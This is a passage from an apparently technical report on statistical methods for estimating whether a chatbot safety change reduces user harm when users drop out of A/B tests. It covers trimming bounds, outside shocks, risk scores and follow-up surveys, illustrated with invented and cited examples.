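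The formula limits the error in describing the always-stayers, not the error in the effect on harm. But the idea of allowing for more exceptions at later dates also applies to Lee's bounds. In the sleep example with the steady weekly gap, the finding that harm fell holds at week 4 if the change has kept fewer than 3.9% of users. At week 8 the limit is 2.0%, and by week 13 the finding fails even if the change has kept nobody. Exceptions accumulate over time, so the company would need to allow for more of them at later dates, while the number needed to overturn the finding falls.

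### Who counts as still there?

All these calculations assume that the company knows who has stayed. If it defines a stayer as anyone active this week, it will usually count someone who uses the chatbot once a month as gone. If the change led people to chat less often without quitting, the company would therefore count too many departures. Using a four-week window would avoid much of this error, but the company would take longer to detect that someone had left.

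Because people come and go, the always-stayers at week 26 may also include some who weren't always-stayers at week 4. A short test can also miss occasional users altogether. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which draws on industry experience, calls the resulting tilt towards highly active users "activity bias". The effect on the missing users may differ systematically from the effect on those observed, and the paper notes that the long-term effect is then unidentified without further assumptions.

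Websites that don't require people to sign in often recognise them by cookies, small files stored in the browser. Microsoft warns in its guidance on experiments that people who clear their cookies can end up in the other version of the test. Many people also have several cookies because they use several devices or browsers. Facebook (2016) reported that slightly over half of its users had more than one cookie in July 2015. In its simulations, based on real advertising tests, a test using cookies needed two to three times as many people to match the statistical power of one that tracked individuals.

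Lost cookies widen the worst-case bounds but leave the trimming share unchanged. Suppose that, in addition to the departures in the first table, 2% of the remaining users in each arm clear their cookies every week, regardless of their risk. At week 26, the company recognises only 45.5% of its original control users and 39.9% of its original treated users. The trimming share is still 12.3%, because cookie loss reduced both arms in the same proportion. The worst-case range for the effect widens from about 55 to 115 percentage points. The staying rates also no longer add up to more than 100%, so the trimming bounds can't be computed without assuming monotonicity.

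Lee's bounds still hold when people lose their cookies for reasons unrelated to the change, but they then cover only always-stayers who kept their cookies. That group may be unusual, since some people clear their cookies after a conversation they want to hide. If a safety change made such conversations more or less common, it would also affect who lost their cookies.

Requiring people to sign in solves only some of these problems. A user frustrated by new refusals might open a second account to try to get the old version. The company would record a departure from the treated arm and a newcomer, perhaps in the control arm. The trimming share would be too high, and some of the harm in the control arm would come from someone who had used both versions.

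Using several chatbots causes the opposite error, because people can appear to stay when they have taken their riskiest conversations elsewhere. A teenager might keep using the tested chatbot for homework but discuss self-harm with a rival. If the change caused many people to do this and nobody to leave, the trimming share would be zero and recorded harm would fall. Lee's bounds would then give a single figure that is correct for harm on the tested system but could be badly wrong for total harm, wherever it occurs. Trimming cannot correct this, because it adjusts only for people who leave.

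### Early results while the user base is settling

An early result can have the wrong sign as well as the wrong size. Dmitriev and colleagues (2016) give two examples from online businesses. Raising prices probably increases revenue at first, then lowers it as customers leave. Making a search engine worse leads people to search more, which increases its share of all searches until they abandon it. The needy goodbyes on companion apps may be similar, since they lengthened conversations but made people more inclined to quit.

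Running the test for longer is the obvious remedy, but according to the paper, long tests can suffer from survivorship bias, unstable cookies, selection bias and apparent trends that aren't real. These problems may affect the results more than any true difference between the arms does.

Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, adds that the mix of users takes time to settle after a change. In this theoretical model, the same number of new people join a recommendation service each period, and some existing users leave for good. Whether they leave depends on the quality of the recommendations and on a personal tendency to leave that the service can't observe. The user base is in a steady state when arrivals equal departures for every type of user.

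In one simulation, a new algorithm improves recommendations by 75% for a group that was poorly served and makes them 6.25% worse for a group that was well served. People in the first group soon start staying longer, while the second group, which is much larger, slowly loses people. The total number of users rises for two periods and then declines, but it stays above its original level until the seventh period and eventually settles about 3.5% below it. If each period is a month, someone running a six-month test could conclude that the algorithm had increased the number of users. With other settings, the loss takes as many as 69 periods to appear, and smaller losses take longer.

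The same process could change a chatbot's harm rate without changing anyone's risk. In Ma's simulation, the group that was poorly served grows from 25% of users to about 35%. Suppose 0.3% of that group and 0.1% of the other group come to harm each period, under either algorithm. The harm rate among active users would then rise gradually from 0.15% to 0.17%.

Lee's bounds avoid part of this problem if the company follows only the people it assigned at the start, because newcomers can't alter that group. But those people had already stayed with the old version, some for years. In Ma's model, the most loyal type makes up a quarter of arrivals but 56% of existing users. The company may therefore learn little from existing users' bounds about people who join after the launch. It could assign newcomers at random as they arrive and analyse them separately, counting weeks from each person's first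 day.

Ma made the model deliberately simple, with only four types of user, and didn't fit it to a real service. The model shows that a misleading transition is possible but doesn't estimate how common one is. Real arrivals also vary, for example when a rival launches a new product.

*Evaluating for the long term* notes that systematic evidence on how effects develop over time is scarce, partly because long experiments are expensive. Companies tend to reserve them for their most significant changes, so the results may not apply to ordinary changes.

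Many long tests also evaluate a treatment that changes along the way. A company that found a dangerous flaw in its safer chatbot in week 6 would fix it immediately, and it might soften an annoying refusal in week 10. The week-26 bounds would then be bounds on the effect of using all three versions in turn. People who left because of the original refusals would still be missing, even if they would have stayed with the final version.

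## Do outside events affect both arms alike?

During a test that lasts for months, a rival may launch a new chatbot, newspapers may report a lawsuit, or schools may break up for the summer. The common-shock assumption is that such outside events affect both arms alike, so their effects cancel in the comparison. Manski's and Lee's bounds hold for the test period without this assumption, but the company needs it to fill in leavers' outcomes from earlier records, combine users who joined at different dates, or apply the result after the test ends.

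### Difference-in-differences

The assumption comes from studies without random assignment. Dimick and Ryan (2014), in *Methods for Evaluating Changes in Health Care Policy*, explain it with two studies of a 2011 American reform of trainee doctors' working hours. The reform applied to teaching hospitals, so researchers used other hospitals for comparison. If B1 and B2 are the teaching hospitals' results before and after the reform, and A1 and A2 are the other hospitals' results, the estimated effect is

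(B2 − B1) − (A2 − A1)

The subtraction removes any improvement that was happening everywhere. Both studies found that the reform made no difference to patients' outcomes.

Dimick and Ryan list two main assumptions. Parallel trends means that the groups' results were moving in the same way before the policy, which makes it reasonable to expect that they would have continued to. Common shocks means that anything else that happens during or after the policy change affects both groups equally. To state this formally, suppose that without the policy, the average result in group g at time t would be

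a_g + b_t + u_gt

Here a_g is the group's usual level, b_t is a trend both groups share, and u_gt is what outside events add in that group in period t. If events affected the groups equally before the policy, the common-shock assumption is that u_B2 = u_A2. When this assumption fails, the estimate is wrong by u_B2 − u_A2.

*Choosing an analytic approach*, which deals with evaluations of American state policies, defines parallel trends more broadly, as the assumption that the treated states would have kept following the other states' trend without the policy. This definition includes common shocks. Nobody can test the assumption directly, because nobody can observe what would have happened in the treated states otherwise.

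### What random assignment takes care of

Users in both arms of an A/B test go through the same week, with the same outside events. If the company could measure harm for everyone it assigned, the difference between the arms would be the effect of the change in that week. This holds even if an event affects the arms unequally, because the arms differ only in which version of the chatbot their users have, so the change caused the unequal reaction.

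Deeb and de Chaisemartin (2019), in *Clustering and External Validity in Randomized Controlled Trials*, describe such a result as an effect conditional on the shocks that occurred. If events add η(1) to the average outcome under the changed version and η(0) under the current one, the effect during the test is

effect in average conditions + η(1) − η(0)

One borrowed example is a chemotherapy trial at a single hospital. An outbreak of *C. difficile*, a gut infection, kills more of the treated patients than of the untreated ones because chemotherapy has weakened their immune systems. The trial correctly measures the effect of chemotherapy during an outbreak, which is probably not what doctors elsewhere want to know.

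Outside events may have affected the two arms differently in the Self-Sufficiency Project, a randomised experiment that paid people for a limited time to leave welfare for work. The experiment found large effects at first but no lasting ones. Riddell and Riddell (2020), in *Interpreting Experimental Evidence in the Presence of Postrandomization Events*, argue that these conclusions need reassessing because policy changes during the experiment made the control group an unsuitable comparison.

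### A rival launches a warmer chatbot

In the sleep example, 10% of control stayers and 4% of treated stayers come to harm. Suppose a rival launches a warmer chatbot halfway through the test. The table is based on the assumption that the harm rates among stayers don't change.

| | No rival | Rival takes 5% of each arm's stayers | Rival takes more from the safer arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control users who stay | 80% | 76% | 78% |
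| Treated users who stay | 78% | 74.1% | 72% |
| Trimming share | 2.5% | 2.5% | 7.7% |
| Lee's bounds (points) | −6.3 to −3.7 | −6.3 to −3.7 | −6.8 to +1.5 |

In the last column, the control arm has 600 more stayers per 10,000 users than the treated arm, instead of 200. Removing 600 of the 780 harmed control stayers leaves the control arm with a harm rate of 2.5%, below the treated arm's 4%. The company can no longer tell whether the change reduced harm, even though the chatbot's replies are the same as before.

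The bounds are still valid, but they now describe always-stayers when that rival exists. These always-stayers make up 72% of users, compared with 78% without the rival. If the rival mainly attracted lonely people, the bounds leave out many of the users a safety team worries about.

An event can also make the result look better than it should. In the running example, harm is so rare that Lee's bounds can't show whether it rose or fell. Suppose a lawsuit over the current version's flattery makes some control users leave, so that 77% of them remain, compared with 78% of treated users. The company would then trim the treated arm by 1.3%. If the harm rates are still 0.15% in the control arm and 0.06% in the treated arm, the bounds run from −0.150 to −0.089 percentage points, which seems to prove that harm fell.

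But this requires monotonicity in the new direction, meaning that anyone who would still be using the current version after the lawsuit would also still be using the changed one. That is as hard to defend here as in any test where the retention curves cross. Before the lawsuit, the change had driven away at least 20,000 users per million. If more than 687 of them would still have been using the current version after the lawsuit, the bounds no longer show a fall in the harm rate.

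### Events in 2026

In late February 2026, OpenAI announced a deal with the US Department of War, and Anthropic said it would not partner with the department. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Kara Lee, 2026) reports estimates from the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower. Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February as on the day before. US downloads of Anthropic's Claude rose 51% that day, and on 2 March they overtook ChatGPT's for the first time. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) links Claude's rise to a boycott.

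The loss of users was probably smaller than the uninstall figure suggests. Sensor Tower doesn't give the number of uninstalls, so a fourfold rise could still be small if few people were uninstalling the app before. ChatGPT's daily users in the US fell 13% on the Saturday but were only 2% below the previous week's level, so much of the drop may have been an ordinary weekend dip.

This event is a fairly good candidate for a common shock because people were objecting to a defence contract, not to the chatbot's replies, but users whom a safety change had already annoyed might have been readier to leave. Sensor Tower can't see which arm of a test someone is in, but the company running the test could check for a difference by plotting each arm's daily retention around the event.

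New models are a more regular cause of switching. *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study of US card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Switching increased around major model releases, and providers kept only 20% to 45% of their paying customers for a year. If customers left at a steady rate, between 45% and 67% would remain after six months. These figures exclude users of free versions, most of whom could switch more easily. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reports that more consumers were choosing Google's Gemini. A six-month test is therefore likely to include at least one rival's launch. It is harder to assume that a launch affects both arms alike, because a new model may appeal most to people who dislike the safety change.

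School holidays can change the trimming share without changing anyone's opinion of the chatbot. Suppose 80% of the control arm and 78% of the treated arm keep using it, and these include students who make up 20% of the control arm and 18% of the treated arm. In July all the students stop, which leaves 60% in each arm and a trimming share of zero. In September they return, and the share goes back to 2.5%. Because nothing is trimmed in July, the upper and lower bounds are the same figure. Under monotonicity that figure is correct, but only for people who aren't students.

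Companies also change their products for both arms while a test is running. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of safety settings that it gradually turned on for accounts it knew or suspected belonged to people aged 13 to 17. One aim was to make the chatbot behave less like a friend. If OpenAI had been testing a less friendly chatbot at the time, the new settings would have changed the control arm more than the treated arm, and the measured effect on teenagers would have shrunk.

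The teen settings might not have reached the same kinds of users in both arms. OpenAI estimates users' ages partly from when they use ChatGPT and what they talk about, so a safety change that altered those habits could also alter who got the settings.

Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* calls the launch a natural experiment. The Institute ran the same prompts before and after it, more than 4,000 in all, and found that some protections had become worse and that, after the launch, ChatGPT missed over a quarter of the crisis referrals it should have made. This is good evidence about the product teenagers now have, but weaker evidence that the new settings caused the deterioration, because the Institute had no comparison group and OpenAI may have updated the underlying model in the same weeks.

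### When users influence each other

So far, we have assumed that each user's decision to stay depends only on their own version of the chatbot. In practice, someone who dislikes the new refusals may complain to a friend in the control arm, and both may leave. Evaluators call this a spillover.

In the sleep example, suppose such complaints reduce control retention from 80% to 79%, while treated retention is still 78%. The trimming share falls from 2.5% to 1.3%, and if the harm rates don't change, Lee's bounds narrow to between −6.1 and −4.8 points. This apparent gain in precision arises only because treated users persuaded some control users to leave. The company would also underestimate how many users it will lose when it launches the change, because the control arm no longer measures how many would have stayed without any test.

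Dimick and Ryan suggest checking whether results in the comparison group shift when the policy begins. A chatbot company could compare control users' retention with that of similar users in a country without the test. It could also assign whole schools or regions to one version so that most friends have the same one, but this would leave far fewer independent units to compare.

### Users who joined at different dates

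Suppose a company starts testing version A in January and adds version B in April. Including people who joined the control arm before April would make the comparison for B more precise, but they joined before any outside events that spring. Drug researchers face this problem in platform trials, which add new treatments while the trial is running.

Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues (2021), in *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls*, analyse a method that adjusts the older control results by the change over time in the results of patients on treatment A. The method is unbiased if time affects every arm equally. In one of their designs, the adjusted control average has 25% less variance than the average of the newer controls alone.

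In that design, however, the estimate for B also includes a quarter of any change in A's effect. If version A reduced harm by 6 points before a rival's launch and by 4 points afterwards, version B would look half a point better than it is.

Whether an event affects both arms equally also depends on the scale. If an event doubles the rate of a rare harm in both arms, from 0.15% to 0.30% in the control arm and from 0.06% to 0.12% in the treated arm, the treated rate is still 60% lower, but the absolute difference grows from 0.09 to 0.18 percentage points. Bofill Roig and colleagues therefore require equal trends on the scale the model uses. *Treatment-control comparisons in platform trials including non-concurrent controls* (2024) also covers methods that rely less on older controls the more they differ from newer ones.

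### Changes-in-changes

A company may have pre-test records of harm for people who later left. The changes-in-changes method of Ghanem and colleagues uses such records to estimate what happened to those people afterwards.

Suppose users report how many minutes of sleep they lose each night. The company ranks the control stayers by their losses before the test and again during it. If the person in the middle of the ranking lost 20 minutes before and 30 during, the method converts 20 into 30. A control leaver who lost 20 minutes before the test therefore gets an estimate of 30. The treated stayers supply a separate conversion for the treated leavers. The company then averages everyone in each arm and subtracts. In symbols, the estimate for a leaver whose earlier value was y is

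Q(F(y))

where F(y) is the share of that arm's stayers at or below y before the test, and Q gives the value at the same rank during the test.

The method assumes that each person's outcome depends on a single underlying trait, such as vulnerability, and always rises with it. It also assumes that the distribution of this trait is stable over time within each of four groups: control stayers, control leavers, treated stayers and treated leavers. Outcomes can still change over time. If exams make everyone sleep less, for example, the stayers' conversion will include that effect. But the same conversion must also hold for leavers, so the common-shock assumption is about stayers and leavers rather than the two arms.

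Predicting leavers' outcomes from their earlier records would fail for someone who goes through a break-up in week 5, loses sleep and stops using the chatbot. That person's earlier records look normal, so the method predicts a normal outcome. Ghanem and colleagues warn that the stability assumption may fail when people drop out because of their later outcomes. The method also has no comparable stayers to use for leavers who were worse off before the test than any stayer.

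Random assignment provides a partial check, because the corrected effect should be the same for people in the treated arm as for people in the control arm. Ghanem and colleagues applied this check to Progresa, a cash-transfer programme where their correction significantly changed the estimated effect, and found no evidence against their assumptions. But the check uses only leavers' earlier outcomes, so it can't detect a shock that affects people after they leave.

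For a yes-or-no harm, the width of the method's range depends on how harm changed among the stayers. If harm became rarer among an arm's stayers, it can't have become more common among that arm's leavers, but the size of any fall among the leavers is unknown. The next table adds invented records to the running example, from an earlier period as long as the measurement period.

| Per million users assigned | Control arm | Treated arm |
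|---|---|---|
| Stayers harmed before the test | 1,200 | 1,092 |
| Leavers harmed before the test | 600 | 708 |
| Stayers harmed during the test | 1,200 | 468 |

Harm didn't change among control stayers, so the method assumes that 600 control leavers came to harm during the test too, for a total of 1,800. Harm fell among treated stayers, so between 0 and 708 treated leavers came to harm, for a total of 468 to 1,176. The change therefore prevented harm to between 624 and 1,332 people per million.

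This result is striking for a rare harm, but it applies to the case where people who leave still get the safer replies. In Ghanem and colleagues' setting, people who skip a survey may still be receiving the treatment, but people who quit a chatbot no longer get its replies, so harm among them could rise while harm among those who stay falls.

### Limiting how unequal a shock can be

The economists Charles Manski and John Pepper allowed for this in a 2018 study of American laws on carrying guns. Instead of assuming that states would have changed in the same way, they assumed only that any difference between the changes was no larger than a chosen limit, δ. They call this a bounded-variation assumption. Setting δ to zero gives the usual difference-in-differences estimate, and raising it widens the range of possible effects. Their results for the gun laws depended on the crime, the year and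 the limits.

The same idea can be applied to harm anywhere in the last table. Suppose the harm rate among control leavers changes by r percentage points after they leave, and the rate among treated leavers changes by r + e. The effect of the safety change, in people per million, is then

−624 + 200r + 2,200e

The part of the shock that both groups share nearly cancels out. To eliminate the benefit, it would have to add 3.1 percentage points to both groups' harm rates, about ten times their earlier level. The unequal part matters much more. If r is zero and e is at most 0.1 points in either direction, the safety change prevents harm to between 404 and 844 people per million. The benefit could disappear once e reaches 0.28 points, which would nearly double the earlier harm rate among treated leavers.

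The company can judge whether that is plausible by working out which leavers would account for the inequality. If 200,000 of the treated leavers fared like the control leavers, the extra 624 cases would have to come from the other 20,000, whom the change drove away. About 3.1% of them would have to come to harm because they left, on top of the 0.5% who were already being harmed before the test.

### After the test ends

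Launch decisions depend on what will happen in later months, which may bring different events. Rosenzweig and Udry (2019), in *External Validity in a Stochastic World*, found that the returns to farming investments in India and Ghana, small businesses in Sri Lanka and schooling in Indonesia varied significantly between periods. According to Deeb and de Chaisemartin, Rosenzweig and Udry combined results from a Ghanaian experiment with 65 years of rainfall records and found that returns varied much more from year to year than the experiment's margin of error suggested.

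Some of that uncertainty is visible within a test if events differ between places. Deeb and de Chaisemartin recommend calculating standard errors from differences between villages or regions as well as between individuals. When they did this for an experiment on rainfall insurance in India, only one of two apparently successful treatments still had a statistically significant effect. A chatbot company could compare countries in the same way. But this approach can't account for an event that affects every country at once, or predict the effect of a kind of event that didn't occur during the test. In Deeb and de Chaisemartin's example, an experiment in a rainy year can't show what would happen in a drought.

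Bounded variation can extend a result into later months if the company is willing to assume a limit on how much the effect will change. In the sleep example, Lee's bounds without a rival run from −6.3 to −3.7 points. If the effect on the same people could shift by up to 2 points next year, the range becomes −8.3 to −1.7. The company could still expect less harm as long as the shift was smaller than 3.7 points. It could base the limit on how much the effect changed during earlier launches by rivals. If none of its tests has run through such a launch, it has no data for choosing a limit.

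## What extra data or assumptions would narrow the bounds?

In the running example, Lee's bounds can't show whether harm fell, because the 20,000 control stayers whom the change would have driven away might include all 1,200 who came to harm. A company can sometimes rule out such an extreme coincidence if it measured users' risk before the test, has grounds for limiting how much riskier the people driven away could be, or finds out what happened to people after they left. The calculations below assume monotonicity, so they may be wrong if it fails.

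### Splitting users by risk before the test

Suppose the company scores each user's risk from conversations before the test and labels 1% of users high-risk. In the running example, 8,000 of the 800,000 control stayers are high-risk. Suppose the score is so good that these 8,000 include all 1,200 control stayers who come to harm, so the harm rate in this group is 15%. In the treated arm, 7,680 high-risk users stay, and 6% of them, about 461 people, come to harm.

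In the high-risk group, the company trims 4% of control stayers. The always-stayers' harm rate under the current version is then between 11.5% and 15.6%, so the effect on them is between −9.6 and −5.5 percentage points. In the low-risk group, nobody is harmed in either arm, so the effect is exactly zero whichever control stayers the company trims.

The average effect across the two groups, weighted by their numbers of always-stayers, is between −0.095 and −0.054 points. This whole range is below zero, so harm fell among always-stayers. Without the score, the upper end was about +0.06, and we could not rule out a rise in harm.

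It does so by limiting how many harmed people the change could have driven away. In any group, that number can't exceed the number driven away or the number harmed. When harm is rare, the width of the bounds, counted in people, is therefore

the sum over groups of min(people driven away, harmed control stayers)

Without the score, this is 1,200, the smaller of 20,000 and 1,200. With the score, the high-risk group contributes 320 and the low-risk group contributes nothing.

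The same formula shows why a trait that predicts only who leaves can help too. Suppose half of all users use the chatbot for work and half for company, and harm is equally common in both groups, but the change drives away only people in the second group. Then at most 600 harmed control stayers can be among those driven away. At least 600 would have stayed under the change, compared with 468 harmed stayers in the treated arm, so harm fell. This result is fragile, because the fall would no longer be certain if the change also drove away 132 work users, and the estimated number of work users driven away has a standard error of about 400.

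Semenova proves similar results for outcomes such as wages. If the part of the outcome that people's traits can't explain varies equally for everyone, the width of Lee's bounds is proportional to that part's standard deviation, so traits that predicted the outcome perfectly would shrink the bounds to a single number. Under further assumptions, the bounds also narrow as the trimming share varies more between people with different traits.

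Using people's traits can narrow the bounds a lot. Semenova reanalysed a lottery in Oregon that gave some applicants access to Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme. Ordinary Lee bounds were too wide to show whether its effects were positive or negative, but the bounds that used applicants' traits were almost single numbers and confirmed the original finding that the programme improved people's reported health.

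### How good the score has to be

Few risk scores would find every case. In the example above, the bounds show a reduction only if the high-risk group contains more than about 65% of the harmed control stayers. Any cases the score misses fall in the low-risk group. The change drove away 19,680 people in that group, so all the missed cases could be among them.

Labelling more people high-risk would not solve this. If flagging 5% of users caught every case, the high-risk group would contain 40,000 control stayers. With a trimming share of 4%, the change would have driven away 1,600 of them. That is more than the total number of harmed people, so the bounds would be as wide as before.

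Even a perfect score can't establish that the change reduced harm among high-risk users if too many of them leave because of it. If their harm rate is 15% in the control arm and 6% in the treated arm, the bounds include zero once the trimming share within the group reaches about 9.6%. In the first invented case the share was 40%, and the bounds for high-risk users run from −10 to +15 points. The score would still be useful there because it would show that high-risk users had the same harm rate in both arms and that 40% of them had left the treated arm.

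Rare harms also make such a score hard to train. The company has few cases to learn from, and most of its labels would probably come from a classifier that makes mistakes. If the classifier misses people who hide their distress, a score trained on its labels will tend to miss them too. The low-risk group would then appear free of harm when it wasn't, and the bounds would be too narrow.

Samii and colleagues use random forests, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, to narrow trimming bounds with many traits. Semenova's method can also handle many traits, but her theory requires continuous outcomes that don't pile up at particular values. A rare yes-or-no harm doesn't meet that requirement, because it has only two values and nearly everyone has the same one. For rare harms, it is safer to use a few broad risk groups with the ordinary trimming formula.

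The company should train the score on other users, or on an earlier period, and fix the groups before the test starts. If it updated the score during the test, the safety change could affect who counted as high-risk. New users would need a group of their own, because they have no earlier conversations to score.

*Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* narrows the range by assuming that always-stayers' outcomes are roughly symmetric around their middle value. That assumption may be reasonable for test scores, but it has no useful equivalent for a harm that 0.15% of people suffer.

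### Limiting how much riskier the people driven away could be

A company without a good score could instead assume that the people driven away were at most k times as likely as always-stayers to come to harm under the current version. This limits the harm they would have come to if they had stayed, unlike the cap M on leavers' harm.

With a trimming share of p, the control stayers' harm rate, h0, is as before a mixture of the always-stayers' rate, a, and the rate for people driven away, m:

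h0 = (1 − p) × a + p × m

If m is at most k × a, then h0 is at most a × (1 − p + pk), and therefore

a ≥ h0 / (1 − p + pk)

Harm fell if this minimum is above the treated stayers' rate, h1. Rearranging gives

k < 1 + (h0 / h1 − 1) / p

In the running example, h0 / h1 is 2.5 and p is 0.025, so the limit is 1 + 1.5 / 0.025 = 61. At that limit, 0.06% of always-stayers would be harmed under the current version, compared with about 3.7% of the people driven away. The limit matches the bounding factor that Chen and colleagues' method gave under monotonicity.

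| Largest ratio allowed (k) | Lowest harm rate for always-stayers under the current version | Least favourable effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.150% | −0.090 |
| 5 | 0.136% | −0.076 |
| 10 | 0.122% | −0.062 |
| 27 | 0.091% | −0.031 |
| 61 | 0.060% | 0 |
| 100 | 0.043% | +0.017 |

The most favourable effect is −0.094 points in every row, because the people driven away might all have been safe.

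A ratio of 61 would be absurd for a harm spread widely across users, but whether it is absurd here depends on how few people account for the harm. Suppose all 1,200 cases come from 40,000 vulnerable control stayers, each with a 3% risk. Even if all 20,000 people driven away belonged to that group, the remaining 20,000 would make up 2.6% of always-stayers, the ratio would be 39, and harm would still have fallen.

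If the cases come from only 8,000 people, each with a 15% risk, the ratio can reach 61. This is the earlier case, where the change would have to drive away 61% of high-risk users. A colder tone probably wouldn't do that, but removing a feature might. Vulnerable people would then make up 24% of those driven away and 0.4% of always-stayers.

The limit on k also depends on the retention gap. In the earlier test with a steady weekly gap, the trimming share reached 12.3% by week 26. With the same 60% fall in harm, the limit would be about 13, less than half the ratio of 27 in the first invented case.

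The company can check its choice of k against earlier records. It can't identify the people driven away, but under monotonicity it can work out their average traits by subtracting the treated stayers' totals from the control stayers' totals. In the records invented for the changes-in-changes example, 1,200 control stayers and 1,092 treated stayers had come to harm before the test. The difference of 108 implies that 0.54% of the 20,000 people driven away had come to harm, compared with 0.14% of always-stayers. The past harm rate was therefore about 4 times as high among those driven away, though given sampling error the true ratio could plausibly be as high as about 7.

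That would be good evidence against a ratio of 61, but not proof. Someone can become vulnerable after the records end, and the subtraction is wrong if the change also kept some users who would otherwise have left.

### Assuming who is riskier

If the company doesn't want to choose a number for k, it could assume only that the people driven away were at least as likely to come to harm as always-stayers. This is often the natural belief when a chatbot becomes less flattering or refuses more. But with this assumption, the company still can't tell whether the change reduced harm.

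If the people driven away were riskier, the always-stayers' harm rate under the current version is at most the control stayers' 0.15%. It could be anywhere below that, so the effect is between −0.090 and +0.060 percentage points. The assumption only moves the optimistic end of Lee's range from −0.094 to −0.090. Under this assumption, the raw fall of 60% is the best possible result for always-stayers, and a company that publishes that figure should say so.

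The opposite assumption, that the people driven away were no riskier than always-stayers, sets k to 1. The always-stayers' rate is then at least 0.15%, and the effect lies between −0.094 and −0.090 points. This answer is clear and almost exact, but it depends on an assumption about a group the company never observes.

The company may therefore be tempted to make the opposite assumption, so it needs strong evidence for it. The assumption might be true if the new refusals mostly annoyed novelists writing crime scenes or security researchers testing code. Past harm should then be no more common among the people driven away than among always-stayers, but in the records above it was about four times as common.

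### Following up a random sample of leavers

Surveying users who left can narrow Manski's worst-case bounds for everyone the company assigned, because it can show whether those users came to harm anywhere. The survey can't be used to estimate m, since a treated user who has left can't report what would have happened if they had kept using the current version.

Coppock and colleagues build on a 1946 survey design in which researchers sent out a cheap postal survey, then made an expensive effort to interview a random sample of the people who hadn't replied. If everyone in that sample answers, their average estimates the average for all non-respondents. Coppock and colleagues allow for some people not answering the second time either, and apply worst-case bounds only to them.

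If a share r of the sampled leavers responds and a share f of those respondents came to harm, the harm rate among all leavers is between

r × f and r × f + (1 − r)

In the running example, the worst-case range for the effect is 42 percentage points wide. An 80% response in both arms shrinks it to 8.4 points, and a 95% response shrinks it to 2.1.

For common outcomes, following up some of the people who drop out can narrow the bounds enough to be useful. Coppock and colleagues tested this design on an online experiment about news stories and political views, in which 536 of 1,980 people didn't report an outcome. Following up 100 of them narrowed the bounds from a width of 3.25 to 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 6.

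A rare harm requires a much higher response rate. Suppose 0.3% of the leavers who respond in each arm came to harm. The company would then need answers from about 99.7% of the leavers it contacted to rule out an increase in harm. It would also need a fairly large sample. Even if everyone responded, 2,000 leavers per arm would give an estimated fall of 0.067 percentage points with a standard error of 0.036, which is too imprecise to be convincing. With 10,000 per arm, the standard error would be about 0.017.

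Coppock and colleagues offer a compromise between assuming the worst about non-respondents and assuming they resemble respondents. The researcher assumes that only a share δ of non-respondents take the extreme values. If 80% of people respond in the example, the benefit could disappear once δ reaches 1.5%. That would mean 1.5% of the non-respondents in the treated arm all came to harm, while the same share in the control arm were all unharmed. Readers could judge how likely that is.

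The design also requires the follow-up to give the same answer as the original measurement would have, an assumption Coppock and colleagues call outcome stability. They warn that a different survey method, a payment or a long delay could break it. A chatbot company would probably break it by detecting harm to stayers in their conversations but asking leavers about theirs. It could avoid the mismatch by also asking a random sample of stayers the same questions.

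Some bias would probably remain, because people in crisis may be the least willing to answer and some former users will have died. The privacy risks are also considerable. The company would have to keep contact details for people who have left, perhaps deliberately, and ask them about suicide or delusions. If someone else in the household read a message, it could reveal why the person had used the chatbot.

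### Using the number of contact attempts

Behaghel, Crépon and colleagues (2015), in *Please Call Again*, showed how to use information on how hard each respondent was to reach. Suppose 60% of the treated group and 50% of the control group eventually answer a phone survey, and 50% of the treated group had answered by the sixth call. If everyone can be ranked by reluctance to answer, and treatment doesn't alter that ranking, the researcher can compare all control respondents with the treated people who answered within six calls, because both sets are the least reluctant half of their group.

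The two groups' response rates rarely match exactly at any number of calls, so this method still needs bounds. But the bounds only have to cover the small difference that remains at the number of calls where the rates are closest, whereas Lee's method trims the whole difference in response rates.

Behaghel and colleagues used it in a 2007–08 French experiment where private firms gave some job seekers intensive counselling. A phone survey reached 493 of 798 people, and the response rate was 13.7 percentage points higher in the treated group. Unemployment registers covered all 798, so the researchers could see what the survey had missed.

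| Method | Effect on leaving the unemployment register (points) |
|---|---|
| Register, everyone | 9.6 |
| Register, survey respondents only | 13.6 |
| Manski-type worst-case bounds | −35.6 to 49.8 |
| Lee's bounds | 0.3 to 21.7 |
| Bounds using the number of calls | 10.1 to 12.7 |

The last range is about an eighth as wide as Lee's. The register's figure of 9.6 falls outside it without contradicting it, because the figure covers everyone and the range covers only people who answer surveys. Each end of the range has a standard error of about 6 points, so the result is less precise than the narrow range suggests.

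The method needs a stronger form of monotonicity than Lee's, because a single ranking has to describe how people react to both the treatment and the calls. Behaghel and colleagues give an example that violates it. One person would answer the first call if treated, but wouldn't answer even a second call if untreated. Another would miss the first call and answer the second, whether treated or not. Similarly, a chatbot user who left in anger may ignore every message, while one who is on holiday may reply to the fifth.

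For a rare yes-or-no harm, the remaining difference in response rates would have to be tiny. In the French experiment it was 2.6% of the control response, about the same as the running example's trimming share and far too large to show a reduction. A company could make the steps smaller by recording exactly when each reply arrived, but it would then have to assume a very precise ranking. Each extra message also puts more pressure on people who have already shown that they don't want to reply.

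### Linking to outside records

The French registers show the advantage of records that don't depend on anyone's cooperation. In the control group, 52% of the people who didn't answer the survey had left the unemployment register, compared with 38% of those who answered. The survey alone couldn't have shown that it had mainly missed the people who were doing better.

Before the test, a chatbot company could similarly ask users for consent to link their accounts to hospital or death records. If the records covered everyone in both arms, including users who had left, the company could measure the effect on those outcomes without bounds.

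Such records cover only harms serious enough to reach a hospital or a registrar, so they would miss most delusions, dependence and lost sleep. The harms they do cover may be too rare for even a large test to detect a modest change. If 0.01% of control users had such a record during the test, a million users per arm would produce 100 cases in the control arm, and the company could reliably detect only a fall in cases of more than about a third.

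Matching errors add another bias, especially if many accounts lack a real name. They hide some cases even when they affect both arms equally, and they could create a false effect if they differ between the arms. People who consent may also differ from those who refuse, so the result might not apply to the users of most concern.

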